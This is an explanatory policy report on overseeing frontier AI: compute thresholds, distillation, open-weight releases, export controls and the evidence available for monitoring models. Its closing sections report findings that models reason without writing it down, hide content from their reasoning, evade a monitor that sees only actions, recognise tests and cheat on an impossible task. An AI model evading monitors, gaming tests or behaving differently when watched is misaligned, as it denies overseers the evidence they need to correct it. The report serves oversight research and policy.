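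That proviso matters because leading companies keep many of their methods secret. The published rates are also averages, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill may fall faster or slower. But even at the slowest rate in the table, a model just above California's threshold today would be matched in about two years by a model just above Europe's threshold, and soon after by one below it.

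### Running a model for longer, or copying a stronger one

Compute can make a model more capable after training as well as during it. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, and often does better if it can work for longer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, driven by reasoning models. California's count includes the reinforcement learning that produces such models, but not the compute they later use to answer questions.

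How far inference compute can replace training compute is uncertain. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a simple rule from Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) that doubling training compute and halving inference compute leaves performance unchanged. By this rule, a model trained with 10^25 operations could match one trained with 10^26 if it used ten times as much compute on every answer. The rule has limits, since a very small model will not solve a hard problem however long it runs. A company with millions of users would not want to pay ten times as much for each answer, but someone who needs only one answer to a dangerous question might. To catch such use, an overseer would have to watch how people run models as well as how they train them.

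Distillation takes even less compute. A developer trains a smaller student model on answers from a strong model, called the teacher. The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability with far less compute than the teacher needed. Ansari lists distillation among the ways a developer could stay below a threshold without regulators being able to tell. To detect it, regulators would need to know where the developer's training data came from, which is much harder to establish than the number of chips it used.

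Distillation requires an existing teacher model, however, and the first model to reach a new capability will usually be large. An overseer can therefore still use a compute threshold for advance warning of a dangerous capability, even if the threshold is little help in finding the smaller models that acquire the capability later.

### Will small developers catch up?

Gundlach and colleagues, who work at MIT, go further and argue that large developers will lose most of their advantage. In their model, one developer always has $1,000 to spend on a training run. A leading company starts with the same budget but increases it about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold, an older and lower estimate than the sixfold one. Their loss follows the same curve:

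*L*(*C*) = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here *C* is the compute, adjusted for better algorithms, and 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute can get below. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining distance to the floor by about 30%. The leader gets near the floor first and then has little left to gain, while the small developer keeps getting closer to it.

With these numbers, the gap in loss is widest after about 3.3 years, at 0.20. After ten years the leader is spending about $340 million on a run, about 340,000 times as much as its rival, and the gap has shrunk to 0.09. The timing depends heavily on how steep the curve is. With an earlier estimate of the steepness, the gap would not peak until about year ten.

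Gundlach and colleagues found mixed evidence from real models. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions, the best models priced between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens (word fragments) had come much closer to the best models overall. But when the researchers compared models by size, a rough proxy for training compute, the gap was constant or growing. The price comparison shows that capable models become cheap to use, but not that a small developer can train one, because a large company may have made the cheap models too.

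Several of the model's assumptions look weaker at the end of 2026. The model describes learning to predict a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether it holds when developers use reinforcement learning or AI-generated data. Both methods can teach an AI system skills that human text does not contain. The model also assumes that both developers use the same algorithms. If algorithmic progress now drives most of the growth in capabilities, a leading company that keeps its methods secret could stay ahead even if extra compute helped it little.

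Two models with similar loss can also differ greatly in ability. Suppose one agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and another 95%. If the task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, the first agent succeeds 37% of the time and the second 0.6%. Gundlach and colleagues find a milder version of this effect, in which the large developer keeps its advantage for longer when a task requires several correct answers in a row. They add that in contests, such as games between AI systems, the side with more compute may keep pulling ahead.

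These objections count against the claim that small models will become nearly as good as the best ones, but they do less to support fixed thresholds. If models above some level of capability can help make a biological weapon, the danger begins when a small developer reaches that level, even if the leading companies are far beyond it by then. A lasting gap between small models and the best ones would help in other ways, for example by giving defenders better tools than attackers. Gundlach and colleagues also see a "governance window" in which the few large organisations with the most capable models can learn how to make them safe before everyone has them.

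### Moving the line

A regulator could update the threshold regularly, but would first have to decide what it is for. A threshold meant to single out the frontier should rise, because frontier training runs grow about fivefold a year, while one meant to mark a fixed level of danger should fall as algorithms improve. After two years at current rates, frontier runs would be 25 times larger, and the compute needed for a given capability would be 36 times smaller.

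Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the European threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. That would spare developers of ordinary models a good deal of paperwork, but it would also have exempted most of the Claude models of 2026 from the automatic presumption of systemic risk. Lowering the threshold would have the opposite problem of bringing in more small companies and universities, most of them harmless.

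The legal process for changing thresholds is slow. The European Commission can amend its threshold, but the AI Act contains no formula for doing so. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the legislature by 1 January 2027 and every year after, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The changes take effect only if the legislature passes them. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency set some of the thresholds itself, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The present law includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

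An overseer would need to know how fast training methods are improving, including those companies do not publish, to set the compute limit well. Kaplan's disclosure shows how far off outside estimates can be.

### Measuring capability instead

An overseer could test models directly for dangerous capabilities instead of using training compute as a proxy. Many leading developers already do this under their safety frameworks. They decide in advance which capabilities would be intolerable without strong safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make biological weapons, and then test each model for them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one such test. Novices work through a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without. If the group with the model does much better, the model is dangerous regardless of how much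 compute was used to train it.

Testing models directly works far better than a compute threshold for small, efficient and distilled models. But testing can begin only once a model exists, and the overseer needs access to it, specialists to design the tests and the power to act on the results. Capabilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

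Loss could serve as an intermediate measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they were better able to understand and monitor their models. Better algorithms lower loss, as does more compute, so a company could not avoid reaching such a limit just by becoming more efficient. Kaplan welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks in using loss. Loss is measured after a model's initial training on text and before reinforcement learning, so two models with the same loss can end up with very different abilities. A government that adopted the limit would also need figures that companies rarely share.

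### Regulating the developer

A government could also impose duties on a company that apply to everything the company builds. California's revenue test already does this in part. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that drops the compute threshold altogether and covers any entity that has spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. An overseer can check spending against a company's accounts, and a company that keeps spending stays in scope even if its algorithms improve.

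In November 2026 California's government recommended that the state go further and set baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Nobody would have to decide which models count as frontier models to apply those standards, but the state would need enough inspectors for every AI company it covered.

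Other proposals limit how a company uses its compute as a whole. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that each company disclose how much of its compute goes to customers, safety work and making models more capable, and keep the share used for making models more capable below a cap. An independent auditor would check the figures. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by a year. The auditor would need a workable definition of research that makes models more capable, and access to detailed logs. In a longer version, Dean and Larsen accept that their basic auditing method could not withstand determined cheating, but argue that further measures could keep the error to about 6%.

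SB 27, a California bill introduced on 8 December 2026, would make such a cap law. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, explain in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) that it would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. The bill uses the compute threshold only to help identify which companies to cover, so a covered company could not escape the cap by training its next model with less compute.

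A spending test works well for companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, which could hardly hide a billion dollars of research. It misses a small group that distils a capable model for a few million dollars, or one that downloads a model and spends nothing on training.

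## What can an overseer still do once a model can be downloaded?

Someone who downloads a model skips training, the stage of AI development that an overseer can see best. The developer may have used tens of thousands of chips for months to produce the weights, but the person who downloads them needs only a hard drive and enough chips to run one copy.

### Why a release is so hard to undo

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models. It has more than 2 trillion weights, according to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026). At four bits per weight, a common way of storing them, 2 trillion weights take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. To run a model of that size, a user has to load the weights into the memory of AI chips. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so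 two standard servers with eight H100s each would hold the weights and leave some memory for the computation.

The difference in compute is larger still. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, and running the model takes about two. Training on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10^13 operations per weight. A very long agent task of 100 million tokens takes about 2 × 10^8, which is 450,000 times fewer.

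Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Few individuals could buy that hardware, but many companies could, and people who need the model only briefly can rent the chips.

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up its controls over users, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its July 2026 analysis. Users can also remove the safeguards inside the model. If the developer takes down the download page, existing copies still work.

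An overseer therefore has to judge an open model correctly the first time. This is hard because users can make a model more capable after release, with better tools or further training, so a model that was harmless at release may no longer be harmless a year later.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Closed models have usually reached each new level of ability before open ones. AISI measured how far open models lagged in cyber skills by running both kinds on the same tests, finding the closed model that each open one matched, and counting the months between their releases.

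Its first test had 70 short tasks. A data analyst might manage the easiest, while eight call for more than ten years' experience in cybersecurity. Each model got five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model that was five months older.

In the second test, a model had to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network by itself. One of these attacks has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it was released. AISI gives this test less weight because it used few networks and a model may get stuck through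 poor planning rather than weak cyber skills.

AISI concluded that leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It thinks its set-up slightly underestimated what the open models could do.

Several others made similar comparisons in 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro across several domains. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks the gap on a general capability index and a cyber index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a personal project, uses scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

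| Estimate | Abilities compared | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb, June | General | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI, May | General | Best available since January | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July | Cyber | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| CAISI, April | Several domains | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |

The lag varies a good deal by skill. When Kimi K3 came out, it beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading models in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But when AISI and CAISI jointly tested it on cyberattacks, it was far behind the leading American models, as The Decoder reports, although it did better than GLM-5.2. That result is less certain than most, because CAISI based Kimi K3's overall cyber score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

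It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI found that it had narrowed for cyber skills, while Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the general gap had widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026. Epoch AI's October figure is at the top of AISI's range of 4 to 7 months, so the narrowing may have stopped, though the two organisations use different tests. Two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made a jump in cyber capability in April 2026. If the same lag applied, open models would match them between August and November, but AISI warns that open models may not repeat the jump.

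All these estimates compare models that the public can use. danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, argues that the models AI companies keep for their own use are far ahead of any open model and that this gap is probably widening. The author works for a company that serves open models, and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument fits leading companies' reports of how fast AI is speeding up their own research.

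The lag gives an overseer time to prepare. If testers find that a new closed model can break into a common kind of software, defenders have some months to fix the software before anyone can download a model that does the same. They have longer if the developer lets testers use the model before release. But a few months is a short time for a hospital to replace old computers or for a legislature to pass a law. AISI also says its result can't be extended to capabilities other than cyber. If the danger were a new biological weapon, defenders would need vaccines or better ventilation, which take longer than a software update.

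### Beijing's choice

Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most capable open-weight models come from China. The main developers are Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. A single government therefore has authority over most releases of capable open-weight models.

Webster has no doubt that the Chinese government could stop companies in China from publishing weights, and infers that officials did not see the releases up to Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. The releases have brought China prestige and spread the use of its technology worldwide. They also help start-ups that lack the chips to serve all their users themselves. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a crackdown, because the state already watches the Chinese internet closely. A cyber threat to China's own interests seems to him a more likely trigger.

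In a speech in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source. His next point was about security and "controllability", and he ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. Webster thinks Beijing wants both openness and control and has not yet decided how to balance them. Some observers took the call for open source as a decision to keep releasing models whatever the risk, but Webster thinks they overlooked the rest of the speech.

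In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, which Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) goes through item by item. The draft would require a licence to export any model that was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least 2 trillion weights, or ranks in the world's top ten on public evaluations. The last criterion would cover efficient models that fall below a compute threshold.

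The commerce ministry promises automatic licences for open releases, which it says would mean approval practically as soon as a company applies (CCTV News' transcript of the ministry's answers, 2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that technology that is already public would be exempt, as would access to models through websites and apps. Public consultation closed on 15 November.

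An automatic licence doesn't stop a release, but it lets the government see what a company is about to publish. Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day the draft appeared, and Token Runner found that one developer, MiniMax, had already registered some of its open releases. If Beijing changed its mind, it could start refusing licences without building a new system. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) also concludes that Beijing is making clear it can cut off the supply, although it isn't doing so now.

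### Rules and rewards for publishing

Governments could also set conditions for publishing a model based on how dangerous it is. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for tiered release, which adds options between keeping the weights secret and publishing them. A developer might first offer the model through its own servers, then share the weights with vetted researchers, and publish them only if nothing alarming turns up. An essay in Just Security likewise recommends basing each model's release method on its risk, and expects attempts to deny open models to particular countries to be only partly effective.

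Two American proposals would reward developers for publishing safer models. Leading AI companies want Congress to grant them an antitrust safe harbour, which would legally protect them when they cooperate against theft and distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) would grant this only if they regularly publish capable open-weight models, each of which must first pass an independent risk evaluation. Hedlin proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety, and pay only on delivery.

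An overseer of open models needs an evaluator between the developer and the public, and both schemes would provide one. But they would also increase the number of capable models that nobody can recall, and a company or ministry that had promised regular releases might press the evaluator to approve them. Hedlin hopes American researchers can develop safeguards that users cannot easily remove, and favours sharing them with China, much as the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. AISI thinks several existing methods could reduce the risk, especially in combination, but that none guarantees safety.

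### Export controls

In June 2026, the United States used export controls against an AI model for the first time. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 because of a possible weakness in their cyber safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The next day, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use it and advertised it as a model without borders, according to Lawfare.

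The administration lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. "Comparable" overstates the match, since AISI's tests put GLM-5.2 level with closed models from the previous winter. But Washington could not have turned off GLM-5.2 the way it had turned off two of the world's best models in one evening.

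In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work on open models, but only at the right chokepoints. Before the weights are published, one chokepoint is the developer's own servers. Afterwards, a government has to target what people need to use the weights, such as advanced chips and cloud computing.

The legal basis for controlling models is also weak. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, giving someone access to a model on an American server may not count as an export. The Commerce Department could avoid that problem by creating a separate control category for model weights, but no such category is in force. The Biden administration planned one, but according to Just Security, it explicitly covered only closed models.

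### Could a government ban open weights?

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answers depend largely on which act the government forbids. A ban on publishing would be the easiest to enforce, because a developer that can afford to train a leading model has offices, bank accounts and a lot to lose. But it would bind only developers in the country that imposed it, and most of the important open-weight developers are in China. Hedlin opposes an American ban partly because it would leave the rest of the world to choose among Chinese models.

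A government could also forbid websites and cloud companies to host the models. This would make them harder for most people to get, but determined users could still download them from abroad or pass them around on drives. To enforce a ban on private use, officials would have to search people's computers. The United States has been unable to keep hundreds of thousands of chips out of China, and a file is much easier to smuggle.

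Even a ban on publishing models might violate the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are particularly suspicious of rules that require permission before someone speaks. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export rules for encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. This reasoning applies less obviously to a model's weights, which nobody writes by hand and hardly anyone can read.

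Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unsettled whether the First Amendment covers model weights, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film licensing case, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, go to court to justify a ban and get a prompt ruling. A regulator of weights held to the same standard would need its evidence ready within weeks, which is difficult if testing a new model takes longer.

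### What openness is good for

The case for open weights rests largely on the same facts that make them hard to oversee. Nobody can recall a downloaded model, so no company or government can take it away from people who depend on it. AISI, which has spent years testing how models could do harm, lists several benefits. Users can run an open model without sending their data to anyone, adapt it to their own work and rely on it not to change. Researchers can study its weights directly, which some safety research requires, including some of AISI's own. Outsiders can study a closed model's weights only if the developer lets them.

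The argument from national independence has become more pressing since June, when customers around the world lost access to two models because of a letter from Washington. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the think tank CNAS, treats the possible end of open releases as a question of AI sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to build and run AI on its own terms. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by a co-author of an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, shows how much national projects rely on open models. Of the 40 national language-model projects that disclose how they are building their models, 19 start from an existing open-weight model and another 4 do so for part of their work.

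The independence is only partial. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Chinmayi Sharma (2026) compares China's open models to Huawei's telecoms business and argues that Chinese companies give the weights away to sell related products and services. CFG, a European think tank, warns that if Europe adopts Chinese models uncritically, it will exchange one dependency for another. A country can keep the weights it already has, but if Beijing stopped new releases, those models would soon be out of date.

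Openness also spreads power more widely. An open letter on Microsoft's website (2026) argues that open weights encourage competition and give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. Brookings regards policies that hold back open-weight models as the greatest potential threat to American leadership in AI. These arguments are mainly economic, but they have a political side. If only a few companies have capable models, whoever controls those companies, possibly a central overseer, decides what everyone else may do with AI. Someone who worries more about such control than about terrorists or hackers may reasonably prefer that nobody be able to recall a model.

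### Large users are still visible

An overseer can still reach some users of a model after its weights are published. A company that wants to serve an open model to millions of people, or to run many thousands of agents, needs so many chips that it has to use a data centre, which an overseer can find. Most users don't want to run the model themselves, and the Manhattan Institute notes that they can get open models from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks. Those companies can log requests and cut off customers just as the developer of a closed model can, and a government can require them to do so.

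The same is true of anyone who wants to use an open model to build a better one. danielms argues that smaller developers could not use open models to start runaway self-improvement, because AI research takes so much compute. Volunteers might pool their machines, as some already do for decentralised training, but they are a long way from having enough compute.

Small-scale misuse is much harder to catch. AISI estimates that one of its longest simulated attacks, capped at 100 million tokens, cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with the closed models they resembled. A thousand attempts with DeepSeek's model would cost about $1,200. Sixteen rented chips would be hard to notice in a cloud company's records, and two servers in a private office would not appear there. To prevent this kind of misuse, an overseer has to act before the weights are public.

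## Can an overseer understand the systems it has to judge?

To block a dangerous release in time, an overseer has to predict how a model will behave. Even the model's developers cannot predict that by inspecting its weights.

Developers can print out every weight in a model and check every calculation. When a user sends a prompt, the model turns each token into a list of thousands of numbers and passes these lists through dozens of layers. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers using the weights, and the last one gives a probability for every possible next token. But none of the numbers is labelled. A concept such as "password" usually corresponds to a pattern across many numbers, and each number contributes to many patterns, so a single weight rarely stands for anything a person could name.

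The only sure way to find out what a model does with a prompt is to run the model on it, and nobody can try every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test. Developers therefore know how a model behaved on the inputs they tried, and have to infer the rest.

### Behaviour, written reasoning and internal activity

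The most direct evidence comes from behavioural tests, in which testers set the model tasks and record what it does. In a honeypot, for example, they give the model a chance to misbehave with no obvious sign that anyone is watching. To draw a conclusion about real use, they have to assume that the test resembles it and that the model behaves the same way in both.

Even if both assumptions hold, testing rules out mainly common failures. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent runs, the testers can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 3 runs per 1,000. A model that failed once in 10,000 runs would have about a 90% chance of passing this test. If people used it a million times a day, it would fail about 100 times daily.

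An overseer can learn more from the reasoning that a reasoning model writes out, called its chain of thought. This text is part of how the model solves the problem. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much the model can work out before producing the next one. For a problem with many steps, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back as input.

A monitor, usually another AI model, can read an agent's written reasoning alongside a record of its actions. If an agent deletes a file, its reasoning may show whether it was tidying up or covering up a mistake. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors with access to the reasoning did better in practical settings than monitors that saw only actions. It also found that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor.

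*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose co-authors include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK's AISI, called monitoring models' written reasoning "a unique opportunity for AI safety" but warned that it may be fragile. The opportunity lasts only while models need to write out their reasoning and the text reflects what they are doing. If a developer rewards a model for reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to produce good-looking reasoning whatever it is doing. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that developers may one day have sound safety reasons to train the reasoning directly, even if that makes it less informative.

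An overseer with access to a running model can also record its internal activity, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. The simplest tool for interpreting this activity is a linear probe. To detect lying, for example, researchers record the activity in some cases where the model lied and others where it did not. They find a weighted sum of the numbers that is high for the lies and low for the rest, then compute the same sum while the model is in use. The probe works only if lies in real use produce the same pattern as the lies in the examples.

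### How the evidence could degrade

*Loss of Oversight*, published in May 2026 by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at AISI, examines how long such evidence is likely to last. It draws on a literature review, the team's own analysis, and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities. It identifies four places where oversight gets its evidence.

| Source of evidence | Why it is useful now | What could weaken it |
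|---|---|---|
| Internal activity | People can recognise some of the patterns | Concepts that humans do not share |
| Written reasoning | Models need text to solve hard problems | Designs that let a model reason entirely in its internal state |
| Actions | Some harmful actions are obvious | Tasks in which harmful and harmless actions look alike |
| Messages between AI systems | Agents communicate and keep notes in text | Memories stored as numbers, or weights that keep changing during use |

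Across these sources they found more than twenty ways that the evidence could degrade. Each was uncertain, but they judged that some degradation was likely unless developers acted. For example, if twenty independent problems each had a 5% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one would be 64%. Real problems of this kind are not independent, though, and most would damage only one source of evidence.

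AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which summarises the report, concludes that current oversight methods "largely work well for today's AI systems" and that developers could still gain by using them more. But these methods depend on properties of current models, such as reasoning in text and a limited ability to game tests. These properties are likely to erode, and newer methods are not yet mature enough to compensate. Developers don't routinely track many of these properties, so some of the loss could go unnoticed.

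In a LessWrong post introducing *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor (2026) personally rated present oversight as "Not great, not terrible" and suggested that overseers may be "playing on easy-mode". The estimates in *Loss of Oversight* cover only the period before AI fully automates AI research and do not extend to systems far beyond human ability.

The experts disagreed on several questions, including whether AI designs that reason internally will replace those that reason in text. If that happens, overseers will lose one of their best sources of evidence, however carefully developers treat the text today.

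Another question was whether a developer needs to understand a model's reasons. Some safeguards can block a suspicious action, undo it or make the model try again without anyone knowing why the model chose it. If these safeguards are enough to prevent harm, not understanding the model's reasons matters much less. If they aren't, an overseer needs good evidence before deployment that the model's aims are acceptable.

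They also disagreed about whether honeypots produce that evidence. A model may misbehave in a staged scene only because the scene is artificial, or behave well because it has recognised that the scene is staged. Finally, developers can train models to be more honest or to explain themselves better, but it is unclear whether the training would carry over to real use. Many of the experts thought that, with enough effort, such training could become a central part of oversight.

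### Reasoning without writing it down

Monitorability is how far an observer can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, written reasoning and internal signals. AISI has tracked it in its tests of unreleased models since the May report. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties it depends on were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

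The clearest result concerns reasoning that models do not write down. AISI gave models mathematics problems without letting them write any working, and rated each problem by how long a strong competition mathematics student would need. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, could solve problems that would take the student about 40 minutes. The best model tested earlier could solve problems that would take about 6 minutes, according to Phoenix Tech's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

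A separate estimate, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, used a wider range of tasks and put the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is imprecise because Astra solved nearly all of the tasks. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by 2030, a level Astra arguably reached within months of the forecast.

Anthropic similarly found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Google DeepMind says that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier versions.

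Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, looked for the cause by studying OpenAI's models. They found that models with lower perplexity after the initial training on text are better at unwritten reasoning. Perplexity is another way to express a model's loss, and a perplexity of five means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among five equally likely ones. They also found that some changes to a model's architecture improve unwritten reasoning. Wang, Low and colleagues acknowledge that both of their measures are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

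If that is right, overseers lose evidence as a side effect of ordinary progress, and a developer can't prevent this just by taking care in the later stages of training. That would be another reason for the limits on training loss that Jakub Pachocki, who co-wrote the paper, proposed in the same month. Such limits would hold back unwritten reasoning along with other capabilities, although a new architecture could still improve unwritten reasoning at the same loss.

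The study's second measure was how well a model can control what its written reasoning contains. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* had reported reassuringly little control. OpenAI gave 13 models instructions about their reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters, and the models complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. Reinforcement learning on one small open-weight model cut its compliance rate more than tenfold. But by November, Wang and colleagues were reporting that reinforcement learning and training on AI-generated data can increase this control.

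AISI also found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they still struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI had told the models to do this, so the result shows that they have the ability but doesn't show how often they use it unprompted. In a simulated environment, recent models also succeeded more often than earlier ones at getting past a monitor that saw only their actions.

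AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but sees no sign that these trends will reverse by themselves. Tomek Korbak, then on OpenAI's technical staff, wrote when Astra came out that monitoring the written reasoning "has no good substitute now", The Stack reported. OpenAI's documentation for Astra, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, treats the model's own alignment as the main protection against misalignment in a large public release, and monitoring as a source of visibility and an extra layer of defence. But an overseer still needs evidence that the model is aligned, and written reasoning has been one of the best sources of it.

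### When a model recognises the test

Behavioural tests don't depend on a model's written reasoning, but they become less informative when models can tell they are being tested. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. In another case, Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

A model that raises the question of whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently, but the effect could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the runs in which it doesn't suspect a test, and in none of the others. If it never suspected a test, testers would expect about 10 failures in 1,000 runs. If it suspected one in 96% of the runs, they would expect 0.4 failures and have a 67% chance of seeing none. In real use, if the model suspected nothing, it would still fail in about 1% of runs.

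More tests of the same kind would not solve this. Testers could make their scenarios more realistic, but more capable models are better at spotting artificial ones. Testers could also discard runs in which the model's written reasoning shows suspicion, but in this example that would leave only 40 of the 1,000 runs, and it would miss any suspicion the model did not write down.

Models can also distort a test by cheating, in which case a high score may not reflect real ability. AISI's monitor for cheating in capability tests may miss some instances, so the institute treats its counts as minimums. In one case the testers had accidentally made a cyber task impossible to solve, and the model tried so persistently to cheat that it triggered a security alert, though it caused no damage. AISI learned something about the model's behaviour from the episode, but it could not have learned much about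 the model's skill from the score on that task.

### Reading the activity inside

If a model can reason without writing its reasoning down and can recognise when it is being tested, an overseer would want to examine its internal activity. Interpretability researchers try to work out what that activity means. Their most ambitious aim is to break a network down into understandable parts and explain how those parts produce its behaviour. An overseer with such an explanation could inspect a model somewhat as an engineer inspects a machine.

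In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team has shifted its focus from trying to explain models fully to work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. A full explanation has proved difficult, and the company needs help now with monitoring models and investigating incidents. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

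The more modest aim of translating internal activity into text is going better. One tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how much a small change in each internal number would alter the model's later output. Averaging these measurements over many tokens gives a table of multipliers for each layer, which converts that layer's activity into scores for words. If a user asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, "Texas" might score highly even though it appears in neither the question nor the answer.

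The averaging also picks up noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved lens that sorts the activity into clusters and largely discards the ones that give poor readings. It found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, though they present the work as preliminary.

Anthropic already bases some monitors for its deployed models on tools that translate internal activity. Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. One difficulty is checking the translations. Researchers can do this when they know which intermediate steps a problem requires, but an overseer most needs the tools when nobody knows what the model is working out.

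### What outsiders can see

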